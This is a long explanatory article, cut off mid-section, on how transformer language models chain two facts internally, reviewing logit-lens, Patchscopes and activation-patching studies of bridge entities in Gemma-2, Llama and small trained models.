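# How transformers compose concepts layer by layer: an intermediate concept first, the specific answer later

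## The claim and the tools that test it

A large language model can answer some questions that require chaining two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model continues with "Austin". That answer depends on Dallas being in Texas and Austin being the capital of Texas, but "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the reply. Researchers call such a question a two-hop query and the unstated middle term, here Texas, the bridge entity. A broader name for this term is "intermediate concept", since it need not be a person or a place.

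Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks as well as their outputs, can examine how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. One proposed explanation is sequential composition, in which the model forms a representation of Texas partway through the network and later layers use it to produce "Austin". *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a small set of components that first infer the bridge entity (here, Texas) and then resolve the output. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) describe a pathway in which lower layers resolve the first hop and upper layers use the result for the second.

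The claim is true only if the model has a representation of Texas, that representation comes before the answer, and the answer depends on it. An experiment can show that the representation exists and comes first without showing that the answer depends on it.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector, the residual stream, at each token position. At the start this vector encodes little more than the token itself. It then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, with normalization left out, as

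h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after that layer's attention part adds its output. The attention part has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position, and researchers often describe it as a store of facts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. This whole process is one forward pass, and it produces one new token.

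*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a 2026 commentary on work by the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the division of labor with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the "Jordan" token, the model combines the two names, and the MLPs retrieve stored facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before the word "sport" appears. The model later selects basketball because the sentence asks for a sport.

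Token position therefore matters as much as depth. In the Dallas prompt, "Texas" could first appear at the "Dallas" token, because the model has already read "the state containing" by then. "Austin" has to appear at the final "is", because the model predicts the next token from that position. Attention heads must carry information from the first position to the second, since no other component can move information between tokens.

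### Why the order of the facts matters

The task can be written as y = g(f(x)), using the notation of *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), where x is Dallas, f maps a city to its state, and g maps a state to its capital. Within one forward pass, layer 12 can use only the outputs of layers 1 to 11. Since g needs the output of f, it must happen in a later layer than f.

A toy model with two layers makes this concrete. Suppose the relevant position already holds both the city and the request for a capital, so that its starting vector is the sum "Dallas + capital". Layer 1 stores the fact Dallas → Texas, and layer 2 stores the fact Texas → Austin, which fires when the vector contains both "Texas" and "capital". The pass runs like this:

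- h(0) = Dallas + capital
- h(1) = Dallas + capital + Texas
- h(2) = Dallas + capital + Texas + Austin

If Texas → Austin is stored in layer 1 instead of layer 2, the model never gets to Austin. The MLP of layer 1 performs both lookups at once on the same input, "Dallas + capital". Dallas → Texas fires, but Texas → Austin does not because Texas is not in the vector yet. Layer 2 then receives Texas but has no entry for it, so h(2) equals h(1).

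This broken model would pass a test on each fact alone. The prompt "The capital of Texas is" puts Texas into the vector from the start, and layer 1 supplies Austin. The model has both facts but cannot chain them. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model answers both single questions correctly but fails the combined one.

*Back Attention* (2025) describes a failure in a real model that closely resembles the broken toy. The model stores the knowledge that links an entity and a relation to the answer in layers 20 to 31. In failing two-hop queries, it extracts the bridge entity's features only at layer 28, so they can activate only the part of that knowledge in layers 28 to 31. The model then tends to output the bridge entity itself, the equivalent of answering "Texas".

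Storing facts in the right order is necessary but not sufficient. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, any two would be in the right order half the time. A model limited only by order should then get about half of its two-hop queries right, and more if it stores some facts twice. But the paper's models, fine-tuned on invented facts, scored no better than chance, even when the researchers forced the first facts into earlier layers than the second. Presumably the earlier layer must also write "Texas" in a form that the later lookup responds to, and nothing in the toy guarantees that.

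Many facts serve as the first hop in one question and the second hop in another. For example, "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" and "Who is Ann's boss's mother?" both draw on the same lists of mothers and bosses. A program would store each list once and use it twice, but a transformer cannot go back to an earlier layer. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) therefore argues that a transformer has to learn each fact twice, once in an early layer and once in a late one. With N people and R relations, one copy of the facts takes about N·R·log N bits, two copies take twice that, and memorizing every two-hop answer separately takes N·R²·log N. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, that comes to roughly 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits.

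The test used small transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, trained on fictional profiles. If a transformer can store about 2 bits per parameter, the two-copy scheme fits the measured capacities far better than either alternative. That assumption is a bit shaky, because the study's one-hop runs reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter. The evidence is also indirect, but it supports the same conclusion as the toy model.

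Results from two ways around the constraint support the same reading. One is to have the model write out its reasoning, so that the word "Texas" becomes input to the first layer and every layer can use it. In this setting, Johnston and colleagues found capacities consistent with the model storing a single copy of each fact. The other is to give every layer the same weights, which makes every fact available at every depth. A 2026 post, *training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, reports that a small transformer with shared weights learned a step-by-step algorithm much more easily than a standard one, which learned it only inconsistently.

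### Other ways to reach Austin

None of this shows that a model which says "Austin" has gone through Texas. At least three other accounts are available.

In direct computation, the model treats "capital of the state containing" as one relation and maps Dallas straight to Austin. A shortcut gets the right answer by association or guesswork, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in text and Austin is a common answer to questions about Texan cities. In the third account, the model holds several candidates in parallel. It might retrieve Texas, the United States and a handful of cities together, with later layers selecting among them, without settling the first hop before starting the second.

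The accounts differ on what an experimenter should find inside the network, and on what should happen if the experimenter replaces its representation of Texas with one of Florida halfway through the computation.

| Account | Where and when "Texas" is readable | Effect of swapping Texas for Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential composition | In early or middle layers, before "Austin" | Answer changes to Tallahassee |
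| Direct computation | Nowhere, or only as a by-product | Answer stays Austin |
| Shortcut | No fixed pattern | Answer stays Austin |
| Parallel candidates | Among rivals, possibly no earlier than "Austin" | Partial or unreliable change |

Shortcuts are the easiest to screen for because they show up in behavior. Biran and colleagues delete part of each query and discard the query if the model still answers correctly. For the Dallas example, the reduced prompts would be "The capital of the state is" and "The capital of Dallas is". A model that completes the second with "Austin" may be answering the full query without first identifying the state. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) found that models including the small TinyLLAMA could still answer correctly from prompts of this second kind, which keep only the first subject and the second relation. The effect was much weaker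 in an aligned model, one trained further to follow instructions.

The deletion test can miss memorized answers. If a model has memorized the complete two-hop answer from its training text, cutting the prompt breaks the match and the query passes the filter. Balesni and colleagues note that searching a whole training corpus for such sentences is notoriously difficult, so they used invented facts instead.

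Held-out questions offer another behavioral check. A model that has memorized each two-hop answer can answer only questions it saw in training. A model with an early and a late copy of the facts can answer a new question, but only if it has practiced the first fact as a first hop and the second fact as a second hop. A model that could reuse a single copy would need to have practiced each fact in only one of the two positions, and either would be enough. Johnston and colleagues held out seven kinds of question, and every result fitted the two-copy pattern.

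One version of direct computation is harder to rule out because it would also produce an apparent bridge entity. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* discusses it for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Champagne might evoke a general "Frenchness", and the model might add this to a separate "is a capital city" signal to get Paris. The two signals could form in parallel. France would still be readable in the middle of the network, but only because the vectors for France, Paris and Frenchness overlap.

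Comparing two swaps can distinguish this rival account from sequential composition. If only Frenchness matters, replacing France with another country should work about as well as replacing Paris with another capital, and in the same layers. If the model computes Paris from France, swapping the country should work in a band of layers where swapping the capital does not yet work. The reviewer thinks Anthropic's data fit the second pattern better. But the reviewer's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B included prompts where the two swaps were comparably effective, so the rival account may hold for some questions.

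### Reading a middle layer: the logit lens

The simplest way to look for Texas is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The model already has a procedure for turning its final vector into words, and the logit lens applies that procedure early:

1. Run the prompt and save the residual stream at one token position after layer ℓ.
2. Apply the model's final normalization and multiply by the unembedding matrix W.
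3. Turn the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function: p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ))).
4. Note the rank or probability of "Texas" and of "Austin", then repeat for every layer.

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes this as assuming that all the remaining layers contribute zero. It measures how close the vector already is to a state from which the output can be read.

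*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of a positive reading. In a model trained on two-hop questions, the bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5 at the token for the first relation. After layer 5, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the token for the second relation. Sequential composition predicts this pattern, and the paper rightly treats it as grounds for a conjecture about layer 5 that still needs testing.

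The logit lens can miss concepts that a model represents, for several reasons. *interpreting GPT* notes that a layer could rotate all its vectors without losing information, and the unembedding matrix would then produce nonsense. Transformers tend somewhat to avoid this because each layer only adds to the stream, but it is still possible. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The lens also interprets each vector as a prediction of the next token. "Texas" is not a likely next word after "the state containing Dallas", so a model might represent Texas strongly there in a form that has little to do with saying it immediately. Finally, the lens reads single tokens, which makes it awkward to use for a bridge entity with a longer name, such as John Lennon.

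The tuned lens corrects for changes of format by training a small linear map for each layer. But it is a poor fit for this question because each map is trained to match the model's final output, so the map can learn to output Austin when the layer represents only Texas. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the plain logit lens does.

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a newer variant, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how much a small change to the vector would raise the model's chance of producing each token, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives meaningful readings in some earlier layers where the logit lens gives noise. The Jacobian lens has limits too. Its readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the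 way through the network, and the basic version still handles only one token at a time.

### Reading a middle layer: Patchscopes

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced, lets the model itself put a hidden vector into words. Biran and colleagues use it to look for bridge entities, and their procedure carries over to Dallas as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and save the vector at the "Dallas" token after some layer.
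2. Prepare a second prompt that lists a few unrelated names, such as Syria and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends in a placeholder "x".
3. Run the second prompt, but replace the vector at "x" with the saved one at a chosen layer.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it starts to describe Texas.

The method can produce a phrase instead of a single token, and it works in early layers, where the logit lens mostly fails. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers and got descriptions of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander.

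Its weakness is that the remaining layers still run after the transplant. The second prompt contains nothing about Dallas, so information from the original question can enter only through the saved vector. But if that vector encodes only "Dallas", the remaining layers might retrieve "Texas" from their own stored facts, and the experimenter would wrongly credit it to the layer the vector came from. A transplanted vector can also push the model into a state unlike anything in its training, which makes the description worse.

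Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every possible layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named the bridge entity. In a 32-layer model, that is up to 96 attempts per vector. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a weak signal, but it can place the first appearance of Texas at an earlier layer than a stricter scoring rule would.

### Changing a middle layer: activation patching

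Reading methods leave the original computation alone. Activation patching interferes with it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the basic recipe, and for the Dallas question it might run like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, say the Dallas prompt and the same sentence with Miami.
2. Run the Miami prompt and save its internal activations.
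3. Run the Dallas prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the residual stream at the city token after layer 10, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Austin" toward "Tallahassee".
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The sweep shows where the relevant information is. Patching the city token at the very bottom always works, since it amounts to changing the word. At some depth this stops working and patching the final "is" starts to work, because the information has moved there.

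This does not isolate Texas, because a patch from Miami carries the city, the state and everything else that differs between the two prompts. A better test changes only the part of the vector that represents the state. Patching from a Houston prompt is a useful control, because Houston is also in Texas, so the answer should stay the same.

The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish "denoising", which puts an activation from a working run into a corrupted one, from "noising", which puts a corrupted activation into a working run. Denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, as they do in a sequential chain. An activation late in the chain already contains the results of every earlier step, so restoring it alone can bring back "Austin" without showing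 how the model got there.

For the claim about Texas, the hardest alternative to rule out is that Dallas leads to Texas and, separately, to Austin. Ordinary patching at the Dallas token can't rule this out because it changes both at once. Path patching is a finer version that lets the altered activation influence only one chosen later component, so it can distinguish a route through Texas from one that bypasses it.

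A null result can also mislead. Some models have backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The original heads then look less important than they are, though some effect usually remains visible. Patching results also apply only to the prompts tested. Swapping Dallas for Miami reveals the parts of the network that distinguish the two cities, but misses the parts that process the word "capital", which is in both prompts.

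### Decodable is not the same as used

A successful reading with the logit lens or Patchscopes shows that an observer can recover "Texas" from a vector, but not that the model uses it. If a model retrieves a bundle of facts about any familiar name as soon as the name appears, as in the Michael Jordan example, then "Texas" should be readable at the "Dallas" token even in a recipe or a football report that has nothing to do with capitals. It would also be readable in the two-hop query, even if the model answered by a shortcut. Barez and colleagues make the same point about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property in a network's activations. A probe can pick up leftover information that no later layer uses. An intervention that changes the bridge entity and gets the matching new answer is much better evidence that the model uses that entity than any number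 of readings.

A tool's failure to find an intermediate concept does not prove that there is none. The information may be in a format the tool cannot read, at a position nobody checked, or spread over several tokens. In Johnston and colleagues' models, the storage capacities and the pattern of generalization both suggested two successive lookups, yet probes failed to recover the answer to the first one.

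## City-to-capital puzzles in Gemma 2: one group of heads for the country, others for the answer type

The Dallas question names both of its relations, "capital of" and "state containing". Some puzzles name neither:

Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,

The right continuation is "Ottawa", because Oshawa is in Canada and the two finished pairs show that the task is to give the capital of each city's country. The prompt contains no country and no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning and each finished example a "shot".

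In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, solves these puzzles. They conclude that it gets from Canada to Canada's capital by sequential "concept composition". The measurements come from the June 2025 preprint, and the version presented at the ICLR 2026 conference keeps this conclusion.

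### The puzzles

Each puzzle has a source (Oshawa), an unstated bridge (Canada) and a target (Ottawa). The source can be a city, a university or a landmark, and the target can be a capital or an international calling code, which makes six types of puzzle. For example, a university-to-code puzzle pairs Nagoya University with 81, the code for Japan. The dataset covers more than 40 countries, with at least ten cities, ten universities and ten landmarks for each. The researchers generated the raw data with ChatGPT and cleaned it by hand, deleting place names that ChatGPT had added to landmarks. Some hints remain because they are part of the name itself, such as "California" in University of California, Berkeley.

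Hong and colleagues tested the model with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20 examples in the prompt. They plot the accuracies without listing the numbers, but describe accuracy with 20 examples as high. The model needs more examples for these puzzles than for one-step puzzles such as country to capital.

Countries are a relatively easy intermediate concept for models. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* measured how well models chain facts without writing out the intermediate step. The best models scored 80% when that step was a country and 5% when it was a year. A mechanism that works well for countries may be weak or absent for other kinds of intermediate concept.

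### Moving a country from one prompt to another

High accuracy could still come from a shortcut. To look for the country itself, the researchers moved activations between prompts that differ in both source type and target type. One of their pairs runs as follows:

- City to capital: "Shanghai, Beijing. Busan, Seoul. … Birmingham," with the answer London.
- University to code: "Nagoya University, 81. … EPFL," with the answer 41, because EPFL is a university in Switzerland.

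They patched the output of a few attention heads at the last token of the EPFL prompt into the last token of the Birmingham prompt. If the model still answers London, those heads have little influence on the choice of country. If it answers 41, they carry the finished answer from the EPFL prompt. If they carry Switzerland, the model should answer Bern, because the rest of the network is still processing a prompt about capitals.

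Bern is the correct answer to neither prompt. This makes the test much more informative than ordinary patching, which checks only whether the model switches to the other prompt's own answer. The researchers call Bern the "type-corrected" answer and score each patch by how far it moves the model from London toward Bern. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a token before it converts scores to probabilities. Let Δ be London's average lead over Bern in logits:

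Δ = mean[logit(London) − logit(Bern)]

logit-difference variation = (Δ before patching − Δ after patching) / Δ before patching

If London leads by 10 logits before the patch and by 2 after it, the variation is 0.8. A value of 0 means the patch left London's lead unchanged, 1 means the two answers are level, and anything above 1 means Bern has overtaken London. A patch can raise this value just by lowering London's logit, so the researchers also recorded Bern's rank among all the tokens the model could produce.

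They patched heads in pairs because neighboring heads in this model share some of their internal vectors. Heads 30 and 31 in layer 24 stood out. Patching only this pair from university-to-code prompts into city-to-capital prompts brought the type-corrected capital into the model's top ten at least 73% of the time, and to first place more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Heads 22 and 23 in layer 35 had a similar but weaker role.

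The effect held up when the researchers changed the types of prompt. They used at least 100 prompts for each combination.

| Activations from | Patched into | Heads patched | Other country's capital in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| University to code | City to capital | Layer 24 pair | At least 73% |
| University to code | Landmark to capital | Layer 24 pair | About 69% |
| City to code | Landmark to capital | Layer 24 pair | About 66% |
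| City to code | University to capital | Layer 24 and layer 35 pairs | About 64% |
| Landmark to code | University to capital | Layer 24 and layer 35 pairs | About 59% |

Patches in the opposite direction, from capital prompts into code prompts, also worked. Patching from city-to-capital prompts into university-to-code prompts made the other country's code rank first about 60% of the time. Codes are probably an easier target than capitals because Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. If the score depends on the first token, the patch only has to produce the right first digit, and Italy (39) and Spain (34) would count as the same answer.

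The patch also fails fairly often. In the table's experiments, the other capital stayed outside the top ten in roughly 27% to 41% of cases, probably because the patch replaces only two or four heads while others still supply the original country. This would also explain why multiplying the transplanted output by about 2 improved results in some experiments. At a factor of 4, the benefit often leveled off or reversed.

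The model might represent Bern as well as 41 when it processes the EPFL prompt, in which case the patch would carry the capital over directly. Hong and colleagues checked the model's final output on such prompts and found that it gives almost no probability to answers of the wrong type. That makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because the model could represent both Bern and 41 at layer 24 and discard one later, as in the parallel-candidates account.

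### What the two heads send

The heads might instead carry information about EPFL itself. Later layers could then compute the capital from the university, and the patch would succeed even though layer 24 did not represent Switzerland.

The researchers' comparison of head outputs is evidence against this. They used 120 prompts whose final source was in Italy or Spain, ten for each combination of country, source type and target type. They compared the outputs of the layer 24 pair using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Outputs for the same country were very similar whether the prompt ended with a city, a university or a landmark, and whether it asked for a capital or a code. Outputs for different countries were much less similar. If the heads mainly carried the identity of the source, their outputs for an Italian university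 and an Italian landmark should not be so similar.

This is only a correlation, and the plotted comparison covers two countries. Patching shows that the heads' output matters for the answer, but not which information in that output matters. The similarities suggest that it is the country.

### Other heads track the type of answer

To get from "Canada" to "Ottawa", the model must also infer from the examples that the answer should be a capital. Hong and colleagues traced this to different heads from those for the country. They compared prompts with the same sources in the same order but different targets, so that only the type of answer changed. The heads with the strongest effects were mostly in the deeper layers. Their outputs grouped by whether the target was a capital or a code, and depended little on the source or the country.

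As a control to test what information these heads use, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so that a city might come before the capital of an unrelated country. These prompts have no correct rule, but they still indicate that a capital should come next. The heads' outputs remained close to their outputs on real capital puzzles. The heads therefore seem to encode only that the answer should be a capital, rather than the full relation "capital of this city's country".

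The depth of these heads is weaker evidence for the proposed order than it might appear, because the answer type doesn't depend on the country. The examples establish the type before the model reads "Oshawa", so the model could represent it before, after or at the same time as the country. Only the step that combines the two to produce "Ottawa" has to come after the country.

### The second lookup

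Hong and colleagues applied their patching test to the MLPs at the last token and found much smaller effects than for the attention heads. If MLPs are where a model stores facts, an MLP after layer 24 should perform the step from Switzerland to Bern. The MLPs with noticeable effects did come after layer 24, but their outputs varied mainly with the type of answer. The researchers conclude that MLPs at this position take little part in resolving the country.

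That seems right, but the test is badly suited to finding the second lookup. Suppose some MLP in layer 30 does turn Switzerland into Bern. On the EPFL prompt, where the answer is a calling code, it would produce 41 instead. Patching its output into the Birmingham prompt would carry over 41 and wouldn't raise Bern. The MLP would get a low score because its output already encodes the answer instead of the country. To find it, one could compare two patches, one from a prompt for Switzerland's capital and one from a prompt for its calling code. A component that raises Bern only when the patch comes from the capital prompt would be a good candidate.

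Without that step, the findings don't rule out the "Frenchness" account of the champagne question, in which a general sense of a country and a separate "is a capital" signal add up to the name of a city. The two groups of heads supply these two signals. Bern's vector probably overlaps with both "Switzerland" and "capital", so adding them might be enough to favor Bern without a stored fact that Bern is Switzerland's capital. The calling codes make this less likely, because a number has no obvious overlap in meaning with a country, but a single digit is easy to get right by chance, which weakens this evidence.

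### Layer 24 is a deadline for the country

Gemma-2-27B has 46 layers with 32 heads each. Layer numbering starts at zero, so layer 24 is the 25th layer, 54% of the way through the network, and layer 35 is 78% of the way through. These heads are therefore later in the network than "early-to-middle" implies. Information about the country is also still being added well into the second half, when the deeper heads are already tracking the type of answer, so the two stages overlap.

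But all the patches in the geography experiments were at the last token, the comma after "Oshawa". MLPs at the city's own tokens may have retrieved "Canada" much earlier, in which case the heads in layer 24 would only copy the country to the position where the model uses it. The heads may instead pick up a representation of Oshawa and convert it into Canada themselves.

These heads seem more likely to copy a country the model has already resolved than to convert the city into its country, as Hong and colleagues' name for them, "bridge-resolving", suggests. An attention head has little room for facts compared with an MLP, and to do the conversion, the heads in layer 24 would have to store the countries of hundreds of cities, universities and landmarks. The same pair also has a role in puzzles about companies, where the bridge has nothing to do with geography. One general copying operation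 would explain both cases. If so, the model resolves the country by layer 24 at the latest, and patching the city's tokens layer by layer would show when.

Related work on a smaller model also suggests looking at earlier token positions. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B handles five one-step tasks, including country to capital. Earlier studies had proposed that the model computes information about the task at each example's answer token, and that attention heads then gather it to predict the next answer. The researchers confirmed that this gathering matters but found that it explains only part of the model's performance. An experiment restricted to the last token could easily miss what produces the rest.

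### More examples, a smaller model and other facts

The patch has a larger effect when the prompt contains more examples. With 2 examples, the other country's capital still ranked around 1,000th or worse in 30% of cases after the pair of heads in layer 24 was patched. With 20 examples, it ranked outside the top ten in fewer than 30% of cases. The similarity between the heads' outputs for different countries also fell toward 0.2 as the number of examples grew.

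The countries were already partly distinguishable after very few examples, even though the patch had little effect. The model apparently represents Canada when it processes "Oshawa" without yet using it to find the capital. The extra examples may mostly clarify the task, which would let later layers use the country already represented.

Hong and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B, a model from the same family with about 2 billion parameters. They found a few heads with the same kind of effect, but the effect was much weaker and the outputs separated the countries less cleanly. The strongest pairs were in layers 15 and 22 of 26, which are 62% and 88% of the way through. With 20 shots, the model's accuracies were:

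| Source | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.7% | 23.3% |

The researchers suggest that larger models have more specialized components, and that the noisier circuit explains the low scores. That doesn't fully explain the pattern in the table. If the model found the country in one shared step and then converted it to a capital or a code, the three sources should rank in the same order in both columns, but universities are the worst source for capitals and the best for codes. The model can evidently identify the countries of many universities, since it gets 57.5% of the codes right. It may be following the wrong pattern for capitals, because a university followed by a city looks like a university followed by its location.

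The company puzzles use 36 well-known companies as the unstated bridge. A prompt might pair a product with the founder of the company that makes it, or a founder with the city where the company has its headquarters. With 16 shots, Gemma-2-27B scored 73.5% on product to founder, 80.7% on product to headquarters, and 88.6% on founder to headquarters. Cross-type patching worked again, though less strongly than for countries. This time the researchers patched six pairs of heads in layers 22 to 35. These twelve heads are 0.8% of the model's heads and include both pairs that carried countries.

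### Small models that learn an offset or a radius

The geography experiments rely on facts that a large model learned from its training text. For a more controlled case, Hong and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with two layers and one attention head per layer. In the "add-k" task, the examples all add the same hidden number, k. Given "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the model should continue with 6, since k is 4.

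Probes on this model located the steps within its second layer. The offset became readable after that layer's attention part, and the sum became readable in its MLP. The two stages fit inside a single layer because the MLP runs after the attention part, so sequential composition doesn't require a concept to be visible for several layers before the answer. Inspecting the residual stream only between layers would show the offset and the sum appearing together.

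The researchers averaged the attention outputs for each offset into a "task vector". For models trained on 4, 8 or 16 different offsets, these vectors lay almost exactly on a straight line, in numerical order, with one direction accounting for over 99.9% of the variation. Steering the model with a blend of the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets made it use an offset in between. If the offsets are 1, 4, 7 and 10, a blend of two-thirds of the first vector and one-third of the last should make the model add 4. The intended answer was among the model's top three nearly 100% of the time. This is better evidence than the probes that the model uses the vector, because changing the vector changes the output predictably.

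In a harder version of the task, with 32 offsets spaced one apart, the task vectors formed a small helix instead of a straight line, with odd and even offsets on separate arcs. Accuracy dropped to about 90%.

In another task, the model had to predict the next point on a circle from earlier points. The hidden quantity was the radius, which ranged from 1 to 4. The task vectors lay on a smooth curved surface in order of radius, and two directions captured 93.7% to 97.1% of their variation. Blending the vectors for the smallest and largest circles again produced points at roughly the intermediate radius.

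These tasks only partly resemble the Dallas question. The model infers the offset from the examples and applies it to a new number, so the offset corresponds more to "the answer should be a capital" than to "Canada". The experiments show that a transformer can extract a hidden quantity and then compute with it, but not that it can look up one fact and use the result to look up another.

### Three groups of heads for abstract patterns

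A similar arrangement appears in a task that requires no knowledge of the world. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B triples of random words that follow one of two rules. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "cat lamp cat". Under ABB, it repeats the second, as in "cat lamp lamp". The model sees two complete triples and the first two words of a third, which it has to finish. Associations between the words don't help, because the words are arbitrary. The model was right 95% of the time.

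The researchers attribute this to three groups of attention heads in successive parts of the network:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the first two and record which position it matches. Their output mostly represents a role, A or B, instead of a particular word.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, look back at those roles from the end of the prompt and predict which role comes next.
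- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished triple and produce it.

The main test uses the same logic as the one with Bern. One prompt follows the ABA rule, with the example "cat lamp cat" and the unfinished triple "moon chair". The other follows the ABB rule, with "lamp cat cat" and "chair moon". The correct answer to both is "moon". But if the researchers move the role from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt, the model should repeat the second word of "moon chair" and answer "chair", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching had this effect in early layers at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The researchers found the retrieval heads, in later layers, with a separate comparison that kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words.

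Yang and colleagues thus patched both the positions where the intermediate first forms and the position where the model uses it, so they could follow the role from one to the other. The last-token patches on Gemma did not allow this for the country. Yang and colleagues also found that as they disabled more of the top-scoring heads in any one group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads from the same layers had such an effect only after nearly all the heads were gone. The roles are not perfectly abstract, though, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contain some information about the specific words.

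Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tracks these heads in three smaller models as the number of examples in the prompt rises from 0 to 10. In Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one example to 93% with four and 99% with ten. Mostly the same heads were active throughout, and their effects grew by up to eight times. The leading heads were in layers 6 and 8 for the first stage, layer 14 for the second and layer 18 for the third, out of 26 layers. The stages came in the same order as in the much larger Llama model. Results for Qwen 3-4B were noisier, and its highest-ranked heads changed more.

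Wessel then patched activations from ten-shot prompts into prompts with fewer examples. With one example, accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. With no examples, patching 16 of the model's 208 heads raised it from 1% to 56%. A prompt without examples contains no rule, so the low starting score means little, but the later heads could use a rule as soon as they received one. Patching the retrieval heads alone reached only 18%, so the improvement did not come simply from inserting the answer at the end.

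Wessel also tested whether the later stage depends on the earlier one. The experiment uses a function vector, an average of head outputs that represents a task and can make a model perform it on a new prompt. Adding such a vector at layer 12 raised accuracy on ABA without examples from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also disabled nine retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%, because the model could no longer turn the rule supplied by the vector into a word. Disabling the seven induction heads instead left accuracy at 65%, which makes sense if the vector supplies most of what those heads normally contribute.

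This may explain the weak patches in the two-shot geography puzzles. The heads that carry the country may work well enough, while the signal for "capital" is too faint for later layers to use. Patching the answer-type heads from a 20-shot prompt into a 2-shot prompt would test this.

The three groups of heads may not be the only way to do the pattern task. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes transformers that learned the task from scratch. They also developed symbol abstraction heads that infer the rule, but they then applied the rule to the unfinished example by rotating their internal vectors.

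## The spouse of the performer of "Imagine": factual questions in Llama and Pythia

The geography experiments on Gemma patched only the last token. Studies of factual two-hop queries in Meta's Llama models and in Pythia, a family of open research models, also look at the token where the first hop ends. A typical query is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

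### An early test of each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) measured the two hops separately. They built TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 queries of 52 types, and tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on it. In one query, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

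For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", which they call the entity recall score. They then checked whether this score was higher than with a description that did not fit Stevie Wonder. To make such descriptions, they replaced either the song, with "Thriller", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Replacing the relation is the stricter control, because the song title alone might be enough to raise the score for its singer.

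For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the full query with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two probability distributions over the next token and H is the cross-entropy between them, then

consistency = −½ · [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)]

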